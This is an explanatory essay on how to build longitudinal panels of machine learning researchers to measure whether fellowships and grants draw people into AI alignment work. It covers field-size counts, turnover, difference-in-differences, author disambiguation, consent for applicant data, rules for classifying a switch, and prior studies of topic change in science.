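# Following individual machine learning researchers to learn what moves them into AI alignment

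## What following individual researchers can show

A researcher panel is a dataset that records what the same researchers work on over time, usually year by year. Sociologists and economists of science use such panels to study how scientists choose their topics and when they change them. A panel of machine learning (ML) researchers could show who takes up safety work, meaning research meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Funders and non-profit groups offer fellowships and grants and hold events to draw more researchers into alignment, and a panel is the natural way to find out whether these efforts succeed. Nobody appears to have published one with a credible comparison group, so the evidence has to come from the programmes' own figures, studies of topic change in other sciences,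 and methods economists developed to evaluate training schemes.

A hypothetical PhD student in her third year has written four papers on image segmentation, the task of outlining objects in pictures. She spends a summer on an alignment fellowship and a year later publishes a paper on how to stop language models from misleading their users. The fellowship's staff count her as a success. But she chose to apply, and she had already been reading about alignment for a year, so she might have written that paper, or one much like it, without the fellowship. Her record can't settle this, because it covers only what happened when she attended.

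### The size of the field

Most discussions of growth in safety research start from counts of papers, which depend heavily on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences on ML, language processing and AI ethics by title and abstract. They deliberately defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This excluded general work on reliability, and a second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side note. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the year's total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Before the second pass, the share was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher.

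A separate ethics class covered discrimination, privacy and similar harms, and had another 1,213 papers in 2025. Including these papers, as a literal reading of "research meant to reduce harm from AI systems" would, brings the share to about 12%. Alignment in the strict sense made up only about 0.7% of the sample over the six years, with 398 papers mainly about alignment training and 113 mainly about scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check.

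*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, reports that safety makes up about 2% of all AI research, on data to the end of 2023. ETO's definition is much wider than Silva and Oduro's and is meant to include anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. Two differences help explain why it still gives a smaller share. ETO divides by all AI articles, most of which are not published at leading conferences, and its data stop before the steepest growth. At Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, the share for 2023 was only 1.5%. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts "responsible AI" papers, a label that also covers fairness and privacy. HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 1,278 such papers at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 the year before. Silva and Oduro found 580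 safety papers for 2024, at a somewhat different set of conferences.

### Entrants, switchers and leavers

From none of these figures can one tell who wrote the papers. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a field has 1,000 authors in one year and 1,400 a few years later. In between, 450 people published research for the first time and did so in this field, 150 researchers switched into it from other topics, and 200 of the original authors left:

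1,000 + 450 + 150 − 200 = 1,400

A field of 1,000 researchers grows by 400 if it gains 450 first-time authors and 150 switchers from other fields and loses 200 people. It would also grow by 400 with 300 first-time authors, 150 switchers and 50 leavers, but it would then lose a twentieth of its people instead of a fifth. Different policies affect each group. Courses and student groups mostly affect the number of first-time authors, grants for established researchers affect the number of switchers, and better jobs for people already in the field affect how many leave. A funder who looks only at the total growth may well credit a grant scheme for professors with growth that came from undergraduates.

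The PhD student counts as a switcher because of her four earlier papers, if her move to alignment lasts. A student whose first paper is on alignment has no earlier topic to switch from. A study of switching alone would leave her out, even if a programme influenced her first choice of topic.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, measured turnover among all computer science authors on arXiv, the server where most researchers in the field post their papers. The number of authors nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, from about 156,000 to about 309,000, but turnover was very large. More than half of the 2021 authors (87,539) posted nothing in 2025, and only 68,081 were active in both years. The rest of the 2025 authors were 203,928 new entrants and 36,574 people who had posted before 2021 but not in 2021 itself.

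Roughly three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published somewhere else, so a first appearance in a dataset doesn't show that someone is new to research. A dataset built only from safety papers would list a professor of twenty years' standing as a newcomer in the year of her first safety paper, grouping researchers who switched fields with students. To separate them, a panel needs each person's whole publication record. Similarly, a researcher who disappears from one source shouldn't automatically be counted as a "leaver", since they may be publishing in another or working for a company that publishes little.

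Yearly averages can also hide changes in individual output, because the people they cover change from year to year. If each paper counts as one unit, shared equally among its authors, the average computer scientist on arXiv produced about half a paper in both 2021 and 2025. But the people active in both years raised their output by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers, while new entrants, at 0.33 each, pulled the average back down. Li and colleagues could see the increase only by following the same people.

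Even a study that follows individuals can count people who switched subfields together with newcomers. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) labels computer scientists each year by the subfield in which they published most (AI, systems or theory). Its count of inflow into a subfield includes both people whose label changed and people who had no earlier label. Its regressions, however, include only authors with an earlier label, so every recorded move into AI is a move from another subfield. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), a study of where natural language processing researchers publish, keeps the two groups separate throughout. It compares established authors with their own earlier work and examines where newcomers' first three papers on the subject appeared.

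### The counterfactual

Splitting the sum shows where growth came from, but not why it happened. If 60 of the 150 switchers had held fellowships, all 60 may already have been moving into alignment when they received them.

The treatment is whatever is having its effect studied, such as a fellowship, a funding offer or exposure to a public event. The counterfactual is what the same person would have done without it. Selection means differences between treated and untreated people that existed before the treatment, and it is the main difficulty in this subject. In computer science, for example, Li and colleagues found that researchers whose first paper had an established co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those whose co-authors were all beginners too. This is only an association and may not reflect the benefit of a good mentor, because established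 researchers choose whom they write with and may choose students who were already likely to stay. In a fellowship, selection happens twice, first when people decide to apply and then when staff choose among them. Most of a programme's alumni could therefore work in the field even if the programme changed nobody's career plans.

What one would like to know is the average effect on the treated. Let Y₁ be the outcome after the fellowship, say a person's safety papers in that year, and Y₀ the outcome before it. Write Y₁(1) for the later outcome if the person attends and Y₁(0) for the later outcome if the same person stays away. With A = 1 marking the people who in fact attended, A = 0 those who did not, and E standing for an average, the quantity is

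E(Y₁(1) − Y₁(0) | A = 1)

This is the effect on people who took part. It does not cover a random ML researcher with no interest in alignment, who might respond quite differently. The second term is hard to estimate because nobody observes Y₁(0) for a fellow.

Difference-in-differences is a way of filling the gap from people who did not attend. As *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) describes the design, it compares the change over time in the treated group with the change in an untreated one:

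effect = (E(Y₁ | A = 1) − E(Y₀ | A = 1)) − (E(Y₁ | A = 0) − E(Y₀ | A = 0))

Suppose fellows go from 0.2 safety papers a year to 1.1, while the comparison group goes from 0.1 to 0.6. The fellows gained 0.9 and the comparison group gained 0.5, so the estimated effect of the fellowship is 0.4 papers a year per fellow. Looking only at the fellows would have given 0.9, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would have given 0.5, including the 0.1 difference that was there from the start.

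The estimate is right only if, without the fellowship, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. This assumption is called parallel trends. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) restates it as the claim that the gap between the groups would have stayed constant, which is perhaps easier to judge. In the example, the gap was 0.1 before the fellowship, so the assumption is that it would still have been 0.1 afterwards if the fellowship had never run.

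*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) uses a short derivation to show why the estimate depends on parallel trends. Subtracting and adding back the fellows' earlier outcome turns the average effect on the treated into the change the fellows went through minus the change they would have gone through without the fellowship. Only the first change is in the data, and the parallel trends assumption justifies using the comparison group's change in place of the second. If the fellows would have gained 0.7 papers without the fellowship, then the fellowship added 0.2, and the estimate of 0.4 is twice the true effect.

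This assumption is awkward for alignment, because people probably apply for an alignment fellowship when their interest in safety work is rising. The comparison would cancel out a steady difference in output that arose because fellows had always been somewhat more interested than other people, but not the effect of a rising interest. A weaker form of the assumption, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* also sets out, requires parallel trends only among people who were alike beforehand in certain recorded respects. This helps with career stage or earlier topics, but much less with prior interest in safety work, which publication records mostly do not contain. A good deal therefore depends on finding untreated people who shared that interest, such as rejected applicants.

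When the outcome is whether someone has switched to alignment, a study naturally begins with people who have not yet switched, so both groups start at zero. The "before" terms then drop out of the formula. Subtracting them removes no selection, and the result is just a comparison of how many in each group switched afterwards.

Three other conditions matter, though they get less attention. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) includes no anticipation, meaning that a treatment has no effect before it begins. A student breaks this condition if she learns in March that she has a place in a summer fellowship and starts an alignment paper in April. If that paper counts towards her "before" year, the fellowship looks less effective than it was. The second condition is no interference between people. If the student returns to her laboratory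 and persuades two colleagues to work on alignment, and they are in the comparison group, her influence on them also makes the fellowship look less effective. The third is that the treatment has no hidden levels. Three months beside an experienced researcher and a few evenings online are different treatments, even if both are called fellowships.

### Never, later, or less well

If the fellowship did make a difference to the student, it is still an open question what kind. Without it, she might never have come to alignment, or she might have come two years later, after her PhD, or she might have come that same year and done the work less well. A programme can have all three effects, on different people or even on the same person, and no single outcome measure captures them all.

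To measure how many people a fellowship adds to the field, rather than how much sooner they join, a study has to record who has taken up safety work by the end of a long follow-up. For example, if 60 of 100 fellows have switched after two years, against 30 of 100 people in a sound comparison group, the programme seems to have added 30 researchers. If the figures after six years are 65 and 60, the gain is only 5, and some of those 5 might have switched in year seven without the fellowship.

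The rest is also a real effect, because people who switch sooner do more safety work. A study can measure this second effect by the date of the switch, or by the number of years a person spends on safety work within a fixed period. If the gap in the example closes evenly from 30 people to 5 over four years, the fellows put in about 70 more researcher-years than the comparison group during that time. How much this extra work is worth depends on whether a year of safety research is more valuable now than later, which panel data cannot show.

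Neither measure captures the third effect. A fellowship that takes people already committed to alignment and makes them much better at it would score zero on both, and a funder might close it. Measuring this effect requires judging the work itself, for instance by having experts read the papers without knowing which authors had been fellows. But only people who do safety work have safety papers to judge. If the fellowship also brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out, their first papers, which may be weak, count towards the fellows' average, while the comparison group has no equivalent papers. The average quality of fellows' papers could then fall even if every fellow had improved, much as the new entrants on arXiv held down the average output of computer scientists. It is safer to compare quality only among people who had published on safety before the fellowship began, because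 the programme cannot have brought them in, though it may have kept some of them from leaving.

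## Building the panel and deciding when someone has switched

The analyst has to settle the list of people in a panel before anyone on it receives the treatment. Looking back at the earlier careers of today's alignment researchers can't show how many similar people stayed out of the field, because everyone on such a list ended up in it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) compiled a list of 20,690 authors from safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences. That list suited the paper's purpose of mapping who writes with whom, but it would not work as a panel's starting population, because everyone on it had already published on safety or ethics.

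The entry rule should use only facts from before the starting date. For example, the panel could include everyone who published at least three papers at the main ML conferences between 2018 and 2020, none of them on safety. These people stay in the panel whatever they do next. One can then calculate the hazard of switching, which is the chance that someone who has not yet switched does so in a given year. If 9,500 of 10,000 people have not switched by the end of 2023 and 190 of them switch in 2024, the hazard for 2024 is 2%.

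A three-paper minimum would exclude many of the people fellowships are for, since students often apply with one paper or none. A study of a fellowship therefore needs a second group, made up of the programme's applicants, who enter on the day they apply, however many papers they have. Each year's applicants need their own starting date, because someone rejected one year may be accepted the next.

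### Collecting the papers

No single database covers ML research well. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free indexes of papers from all fields, DBLP is a bibliography of computer science, and OpenReview is the website where several large ML conferences handle submissions and reviews. In *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*, David Jurgens used all four and two archives of conference proceedings to assemble 141,710 papers from 23 conferences and journals, including 63,132 on natural language processing (NLP). Papers at ML conferences often lack a DOI, the identifier that most journals attach to an article, so he also matched copies of the same paper by title within each venue and year.

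DBLP has no abstracts, which a classifier needs to sort papers by topic. Roytburg and Miller got them from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview. Even with six sources, Jurgens had abstracts for only 91% of the papers in his dataset and classified the rest by title alone.

Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv preprints, partly because they aren't peer reviewed and partly because the same work may appear again at a conference. A study of switching has more reason to include them. Someone's first alignment project may never get beyond a preprint or a workshop, so a panel limited to the main conferences could miss the switch or date it too late. The analyst can avoid double counting by treating the preprint and the conference version as one paper, dated by whichever came first. Titles sometimes change between versions, so matching should also use the authors and the abstract.

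The analyst should download all the panel's OpenAlex data at one time and keep that copy. After OpenAlex rebuilt its software in 2025, Iremonger (2025), in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in authors*, reported on its user forum that only 30% of the author identifiers attached to papers still matched the separate author file, down from 98.9%. This is one user's experience, but OpenAlex also changes its author records deliberately. In September 2026, it merged smaller profiles into larger ones with the same ORCID, an identifier that researchers can register for themselves. An analyst who added a fresh download every year could mistake such corrections for people entering or leaving research.

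### Separating people who share a name

OpenAlex's help page *Disambiguation* points out that "J. Smith", "John Smith" and "John A. Smith" may be one person or three. If a database puts a researcher's early vision papers under one profile and her later safety papers under another, the panel will record a vision researcher who stopped publishing and a newcomer to alignment. If it merges two people with the same name, one working on vision and the other on alignment, the panel may record a switch that nobody made.

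Both errors are common. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) compares OpenAlex with Dimensions, a commercial database, for researchers at 30 institutions. OpenAlex split 35.1% of the researchers across more than one identifier, and Dimensions split 19.6%. More than half of the OpenAlex identifiers attached to journal articles have only one publication, but excluding these lowers its figure only to 32.8%. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, found the papers of the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin split across three profiles. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found the opposite error in a profile under the name Xiaohong Chen, which had 19,030 publications.

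*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) also reports that errors are especially frequent for Chinese names. One example is "zhang, zhiguo", whose papers fall into three unrelated sets of institutions and probably belong to three people. If a fellowship admits few people with Chinese names and the comparison group contains many, these errors will produce more false switches in the comparison group and make the fellowship look less effective than it was.

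Switchers are probably also more likely than other researchers to have their papers split between two or more OpenAlex profiles. OpenAlex uses names, institutions and co-authors to decide whether two papers have the same author. A researcher who moves into alignment may change her institution and her co-authors in the same year, which leaves little but her name to connect her old papers with her new ones. A matching ORCID would settle most of these cases, and OpenAlex's guide to checking profiles treats one as close to conclusive. But Jurgens could find an ORCID for only 17.7% of the people who had written an NLP paper.

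*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, describes a procedure that a panel could adapt. It starts from OpenAlex's identifiers, merges those that share an ORCID, and uses surname and first initial only as a last resort. The study then checked productive authors with the same name and found 164 possible splits that the procedure had missed. These were negligible there, because merging them all would have added at most 123 links to a network of 83,035. But 164 split careers could be a serious problem in a panel with 100 real switchers. It is therefore worth checking by hand every treated person, every apparent switcher, and a random sample of those who seem to have stayed in their field or stopped publishing. Whoever does the checking should not know who was in the programme.

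### Linking fellowships, grants and jobs

Many programmes publish the names of their alumni, and the analyst can match these to publication records by name, university and year. The affiliations on papers are a poor substitute for these lists, because fellows often list their university and mention the fellowship only in the acknowledgements. *OpenAlex* also reports that affiliations are frequently missing from the database, and in one record the software had mixed the author's institution with organisations from the funding statement.

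Grants are becoming easier to trace. According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), the database now holds grants from more than 30 funders, including the US National Science Foundation, as separate records. For private foundations that support alignment, the analyst may still need the foundations' own lists.

Job histories are harder to get. Rice's website, AI Watch, lists 9,061 positions at organisations connected with AI safety, but 6,172 of them have no end date and 1,109 have no start date. A missing end date may mean the person still has the job or nobody recorded when it ended. Recorded starts fall from 931 in 2021 to 534 in 2023, even though safety papers were increasing quickly, so the decline probably reflects less data entry rather than less hiring. The site's last update was in June 2024. It also lists 363 people under OpenAI, many of whom do not do safety work, so an employer's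 name is not enough to identify a safety job.

OpenReview profiles, where researchers enter their own education and employment, are another source. Jurgens used them to find the year people began their PhDs. Of the 1,228 doctoral students he could study, 1,010 came from OpenReview, 150 from ORCID and 68 from thesis records. He could trace a supervisor's earlier publications for only 374 of these students. Since OpenReview mainly served general ML conferences until 2021, it under-represents students who published elsewhere.

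### Consent to use application records

Rejected applicants are often the most useful comparison group, but rosters leave them out. Their names are in the programme's own files, along with reviewers' scores and application essays. Jurgens used only public records, including education histories that researchers had chosen to publish, and reported results only for groups. Application files are different because applicants wrote them in confidence to get a place and may not want anyone to know they were rejected.

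The simplest solution is to ask for consent on the application form. The question should be separate from the rest of the application, and the people who choose the fellows should not see the answer. Applicants need to know that the study will link their scores and the decision to their later papers and jobs, how long it will follow them, who will hold the data and how they can withdraw. Essays and reviewers' scores can stay with the programme if the study needs only a total score. Reference letters need separate treatment because referees have an interest in them too.

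Asking for consent later is possible but biases the sample. Suppose a programme rejected 200 people, 60 of whom switched anyway. When it writes to all 200 years later, 48 of the switchers agree to take part, but only 56 of the other 140 do, because the rest have lost interest. Among those who agreed, 46% switched, although the true figure is 30%. Using them as the comparison group would make the programme look 16 percentage points less effective than it was. European data protection law recognises grounds for research other than consent, and a US ethics board can waive consent under certain conditions, which usually include minimal risk and a study that would be impracticable without the waiver. Where a board allows it, the programme can at least compare the average scores of people who agreed and people who did not.

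Removing names is not enough to anonymise data from a small programme. If there were only 30 fellows, someone's PhD year, university and research topics may identify them. An independent group can match the applicants to their papers, replace the names with codes, and give the analyst only the variables the study needs.

### Choosing the time unit

Papers reflect what people were doing some time before publication, so the calendar year is an imperfect unit, though the obvious one. Schäfermeier, Stumme and Hanika (2022), in *Mapping Research Trajectories*, followed about 1,000 prominent ML researchers through 22 topics. To allow for publication delays, they took each researcher's position in a given year as the average over that year and the two before it. Their example plots include only years with at least three papers.

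Averaging a researcher's safety share over three years reduces fluctuations but blurs the date of a switch. Someone who wrote nothing on safety through 2023 and only safety papers from 2024 would have a safety share of one third in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and 100% only in 2026. If a switch were defined as a share above half, it would be dated to 2025, a year late. It is better to store the date each paper first appeared and group the papers into longer periods afterwards. For people who publish once a year, a single year's share can only be 0 or 100%, so they need periods of two or three years. A study of a summer fellowship also needs the exact dates, to show whether a paper came out before or after the fellowship.

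### A worked panel of NLP researchers

Jurgens built such a panel from a database of 320,775 authors. He kept the 50,552 who had published at one of the study's venues between 2015 and 2020. Of these, he kept the 5,403 who had at least three NLP papers in that period and had devoted at least half their output to NLP. He then dropped anyone without an NLP paper between 2021 and 2026, and compared the earlier and later publications of the remaining 4,181.

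For each author, he calculated how the share of papers at each type of venue had changed between the two periods. The average share at general ML venues rose by 8.6 percentage points. It also rose when he used each of the other years from 2017 to 2022 as the dividing line, with shorter periods on either side, so the increase did not depend on choosing 2020.

These authors moved between venues, but they didn't necessarily change topics. Someone who used to send work on machine translation to an NLP conference and now sends it to a general ML conference counts as having moved in this study. Jurgens tried to separate changes of venue from changes of topic using broad subject categories. He attributed 58% of the gain at general ML venues to people choosing different venues for the same topics, and most of the rest to people working on different topics. A panel for alignment can assemble and filter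 data the way he did, but it has to classify papers by their content.

The panel should not use Jurgens's last filter, which removed all 1,222 authors, more than a fifth of the 5,403, who had no later NLP paper in his data. He describes the filter as removing people who had left research. Some may have retired or joined companies that publish little, but others may have taken up a different subject, and a study of topic change needs to include them.

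### People who stop publishing

Attrition, the loss of people from the panel, is a particular problem in alignment. Some researchers join companies that publish little, and others move to non-profits and write mainly blog posts. Both groups may be working on alignment full time, but in a panel built from papers they would appear to have left research.

Missing people can make the estimate very uncertain. Suppose that of 100 fellows, 40 publish mainly on safety afterwards, 35 publish on other things and 25 disappear. In a comparison group of 100, the numbers are 20, 70 and 10. If the analyst drops the missing people, 53% of the fellows and 22% of the comparison group have switched, a gap of 31 points. If none of the missing fellows switched and all the missing people in the comparison group did, the gap is 10 points (40% against 30%). In the opposite case it is 45 points (65% against 20%).

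The study can narrow this range by looking for the missing people on company websites, in professional profiles and on the forums where alignment researchers post. The search has to be equally thorough in both groups. Programmes tend to keep in touch with their alumni and lose contact with everyone else, so a study that relied on programme records would find more switchers among the fellows even if the fellows had switched no more often than the others. The panel should also record separately who went to a company, who went to a non-profit and who could not be traced, because the survival models discussed later can treat a move to industry as a separate outcome.

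### Rules for deciding that someone has switched

The PhD student from the earlier example had four papers on image segmentation when she started her fellowship. Suppose in the first year afterwards she publishes her alignment paper and two more segmentation papers that were nearly finished when she started. In the second year she publishes two alignment papers. In the third year she publishes one more, then takes a job on a safety team.

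If the first safety paper counts as the switch, she switched in the first year. If most of a year's papers have to be on safety, she switched in the second. A rule that requires a majority in two consecutive years also gives the second year, but the analyst has to wait until the end of the third to apply it. A rule based on jobs gives the third year. Two studies of the same fellowship could easily disagree about its effect after one year just because they define switching differently.

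Dating a switch from someone's first safety paper gives the earliest date, but it includes people who contributed to one project and went back to their old work. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's dataset, only 4,564 had written at least two of its 6,442 safety and ethics papers. Some of the others will write more, but many may have joined for a single project. On papers with many authors, the people in the middle of the list may have had little say in the topic. Jurgens counted only papers on which someone was first or last author, which in computer science usually means the person who did most of the work or the one who supervised it. This reduced the number of author-paper pairs from 90,400 to 54,257.

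A majority rule removes most visitors, but without a minimum number of papers, it will count one safety paper in a quiet year as a switch. It also misses professors who run a large alignment project alongside a bigger laboratory. Requiring a lasting majority comes closest to what "switch" should mean, but that rule cannot classify anyone who has only just moved. It also misses people who join a company after their first safety papers, unless the panel counts jobs as well.

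Another approach measures how far someone's work has moved. Let a be the shares of a person's earlier papers that fall into each topic and b the same for later papers. The distance between them is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 if the mix is unchanged and 1 if the two periods have no topic in common. If someone goes from 90% vision and 10% robotics to 30% vision, 10% robotics and 60% alignment, the distance is about 0.54. It would be the same if the 60% were medical imaging, counted as a separate topic, so the distance can show that someone moved but not that they moved into alignment. The same formula works with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a paper's content. Pivot size, which the next section covers, applies the same idea to the journals that papers cite.

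The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the topics. Jurgens compared NLP authors who had moved away from NLP venues with those who had stayed. On OpenAlex's subject categories, both groups had changed topics equally little, with a typical distance of about 0.05. About 74% of the papers were in a single category, "Artificial Intelligence", so a small distance was to be expected. When he divided the papers into 50 clusters by their text, the authors who had moved had changed topics noticeably more than those who had stayed. A move from ordinary reinforcement learning to alignment would probably not show up in the broad categories either.

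### How many of the switches are real

Switching is rare, so even a good classifier can produce more false switches than real ones. A panel might have 10,000 researchers, each with three papers after the starting date. Suppose 100 of them have truly switched and write only safety papers, while the other 9,900 write none. The classifier recognises 90% of safety papers (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 98% of the others (its specificity). This example assumes for now that the classifier's errors are independent, so a mistake on one of a person's papers doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely.

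If one paper is enough for a switch, the chance that a person with no safety papers will be counted by mistake is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.0588

which gives about 582 false switches among 9,900 people. The rule also finds nearly all of the 100 real switchers, but they make up only 15% of the total. This percentage is the rule's precision. If the rule requires two of the three papers, the chance of a mistake is

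3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 12 false switches. The rule still finds 97 of the real switchers, and its precision is 89%.

| Safety papers required | Real switchers found | False switches | Precision | Precision if a person's papers are all right or all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 100 | 582 | 15% | 31% |
| Two of three | 97 | 12 | 89% | 31% |
| All three | 73 | fewer than 1 | over 99% | 31% |

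The last column drops the assumption that the classifier's errors are independent. A person's papers tend to resemble one another, so a classifier that mistakes one paper on a borderline topic for safety work will probably mistake the next one too. In the extreme case, it gets either all of a person's papers right or all of them wrong. It then finds 90 real switchers and 198 false ones under every rule, so requiring more papers doesn't help. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the classifier flags every paper by 1% of the non-switchers and makes its other mistakes at random, while its overall specificity stays at 98%, the two-paper rule produces about 102 false switches and its precision falls to 49%.

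Checking researchers' earlier papers helps with these errors. If the classifier has always mislabeled someone's work as safety research, it will also have mislabeled her papers from before the starting date, and the entry rule will exclude her. The check misses errors that begin later, for example when a person moves from a topic the classifier handles well to one that it mislabels as safety.

A specificity of 98% may be optimistic. Jurgens checked his NLP classifier against 402 papers he labelled by hand. At general ML venues, 79% of the papers it marked as NLP were correct, and it found 92% of the NLP papers. Combined with the share of papers it marked, these figures imply a specificity of about 96%. If errors were independent, the two-paper rule would then produce 46 false switches and have a precision of 68%. Safety is a different topic, so a panel should test its own classifier on papers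 from its own population. The sample should include several papers by each of a few hundred authors, because a sample of unrelated papers can't show how strongly errors are correlated across one author's papers.

For most studies, a sensible main rule would count someone as having switched if, after a starting period with no safety papers, they publish at least two over two or three years and these make up at least half of their output. Someone who stops publishing but takes a job in safety research should also count. The analyst should choose the rule before seeing who was treated, then repeat the analysis with a looser rule and a stricter one.

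### Relabelling and changes in the category

A researcher can also be classified as working on safety without changing what she does. She may have spent years testing how easily misleading inputs fool a model and calling this robustness, then begun to call the same work safety because funders or students find that more attractive. Classifiers that read only titles and abstracts, such as Jurgens's and Silva and Oduro's, are vulnerable to this relabeling because that is where authors explain what their work is for. A grant reserved for safety research gives its recipients a reason to relabel, so the error can be larger among them than among other researchers.

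The method by which Jurgens separated changes of topic from changes of venue can also help here. For each narrow topic t, let w be the share of the group's papers on that topic and s the share of those papers that the classifier labels as safety. The change in the group's overall safety share is then

Σ (w₁ − w₀) s₀ + Σ w₀ (s₁ − s₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀)(s₁ − s₀)

where 0 marks the earlier period, 1 the later one, and Σ adds up over all topics. The first term captures people moving to topics that were already more safety-related. The second captures a new label on the same topics, and the third is the part that needs both. Suppose robustness goes from 20% to 30% of a group's papers, the safety label goes from 10% to 50% of robustness papers, and no other paper has the label. The group's safety share rises from 2% to 15%. Of these 13 points, 1 comes from the change of topic, 8 from the new label and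 4 from the combination.

This works only if the topics do not depend on the label. Clustering papers by their abstracts might put relabelled papers in a new group, which would look like a change of topic. Grouping papers by their methods, datasets or references is safer. For the researchers who matter most, experts can compare the experiments in earlier and later papers with the introductions and authors' names removed.

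A panel can also record a switch when a researcher's topic hasn't changed. Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety work but treat the robustness of narrow image models as reliability. That distinction is reasonable for their purpose, but in a panel, someone who has always studied such attacks and moved from image models to language models along with the rest of ML would count as a switcher.

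Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, poses the same problem on a larger scale. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it, and it is now a standard step in building commercial chatbots. Counting every RLHF paper as alignment would mean that someone who uses the technique to make a chatbot better at arithmetic is recorded as having switched, while counting none would miss people who worked on it early because they were worried about safety.

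One could judge each paper by its purpose, as Silva and Oduro did when they removed papers in which safety was only a side note, but purpose is evidently hard to judge from an abstract. When they repeated this step with a second model, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 85% of cases. Since most papers passed, much of this agreement could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.46, although another measure that handles such lopsided data better gave 0.79.

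Researchers building a panel should therefore apply one written definition to every year, then count the switches again without RLHF and the other borderline topics. If a fellowship's apparent effect disappears in the second count, most of the fellows who seemed to switch were working on techniques that other ML researchers were also taking up.

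## How often, when and how far scientists change topics

Before building a panel, it helps to know how many researchers take up a new subject when no programme encourages them. In a comparison group of 300 people followed for five years, a 2% yearly chance of switching would give about 29 switches. A 0.1% chance would give one or two, too few to compare with anything. Rates from studies of other sciences can't be used directly for alignment, because they count moves to any topic and alignment is one small destination. These studies are more useful for learning when people move, how far they go and what part their co-authors play.

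### Switching over a career

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied physicists' publications in American Physical Society journals. For each physicist, they linked any two papers that shared a reference, used an algorithm to group the linked papers into clusters, and counted each cluster of more than two papers as a topic. The method needs long publication lists, so the main analysis covers only the 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers in these journals. These physicists typically had about four topics each, and half of them had over 70% of their papers in their three largest topics.

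Zeng and colleagues measured switching as the chance that two consecutive papers by the same person were on different topics. This chance was low early in a career and peaked around the 20th year. The most productive tenth of physicists switched less than average in their first 12 years and more than average after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Zeng and colleagues suggest that young scientists avoid switching because they cannot risk failing. They also point out that some may switch often early on because their work is going badly, so switching could be a result of low output rather than its cause.

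These figures count every change of topic from one paper to the next, including switches back and forth, so they don't show how often researchers move from one field to another. For example, two researchers might each write three papers on vision and three on alignment. One writes all her vision papers first and then moves into alignment, so her topic changes at one of five steps, or 20%. The other keeps working on both subjects and alternates between them, so his topic changes at every step, or 100%.

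The same problem affects the rise in switching that gave the paper its title. Zeng and colleagues' 2018 preprint compares physicists who began their careers between 1950 and 1960 with those who began between 1970 and 1980. Both groups had about the same number of topics, but the later group switched more often because its members tended to work on several topics at once, while earlier physicists finished one before starting another. The rise therefore doesn't show that physicists became more willing to leave a subject.

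The career pattern also comes from an unusual group, because even the early-career data cover only people who went on to publish at least 50 papers. Lowering the minimum to 20 papers gave similar results, as did a separate dataset of computer scientists, but 20 papers is still far more than most fellowship applicants will ever write. A panel can conclude from the study that career stage matters enough to match on. If the fellows are mostly third-year PhD students and the comparison group is mostly professors, the two groups would probably change topics at different rates even without a fellowship.

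### How often and how far

Someone who moves between image segmentation, object tracking and pose estimation changes topic often but never goes far. Someone else may spend ten years on segmentation and then start writing about how to supervise language models. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023) measures the frequency and distance of topic changes separately. Frequency is the share of a person's papers that include at least one area missing from their previous five. Distance is the average distance between the topics of each paper and those of the previous five. Two topics are close if they tend to appear together in papers or to share neighbouring topics.

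Yang and colleagues split each career in two and used the earlier part to predict citations in the later one. Scientists who switched often between closely related topics, the "conservative adventurers" of the paper's title, received up to 19% more citations per later paper than others. The main results are for 25,245 physicists with at least ten papers each, and the pattern also held in chemistry and biomedicine.

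Earlier studies disagreed about whether scientists who switch topics are cited more or less, and Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Successful scientists are less likely to switch afterwards, so a simple comparison sets successful people who stayed against less successful people who moved. Once the analysis controlled for past success, the negative association between frequent switching and citations disappeared. An alignment panel could easily have the same problem. If well-cited researchers rarely apply for fellowships, a comparison group with a stronger citation record will probably also switch less.

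To test whether the pattern would work as a deliberate strategy, Yang and colleagues looked at scientists whose behaviour changed sharply, and weighted the data so that they resembled other scientists on recorded characteristics. Those who became conservative adventurers did better afterwards. But a new laboratory or an unusually good idea could have produced both the new pattern and the citations, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show why anyone switched.

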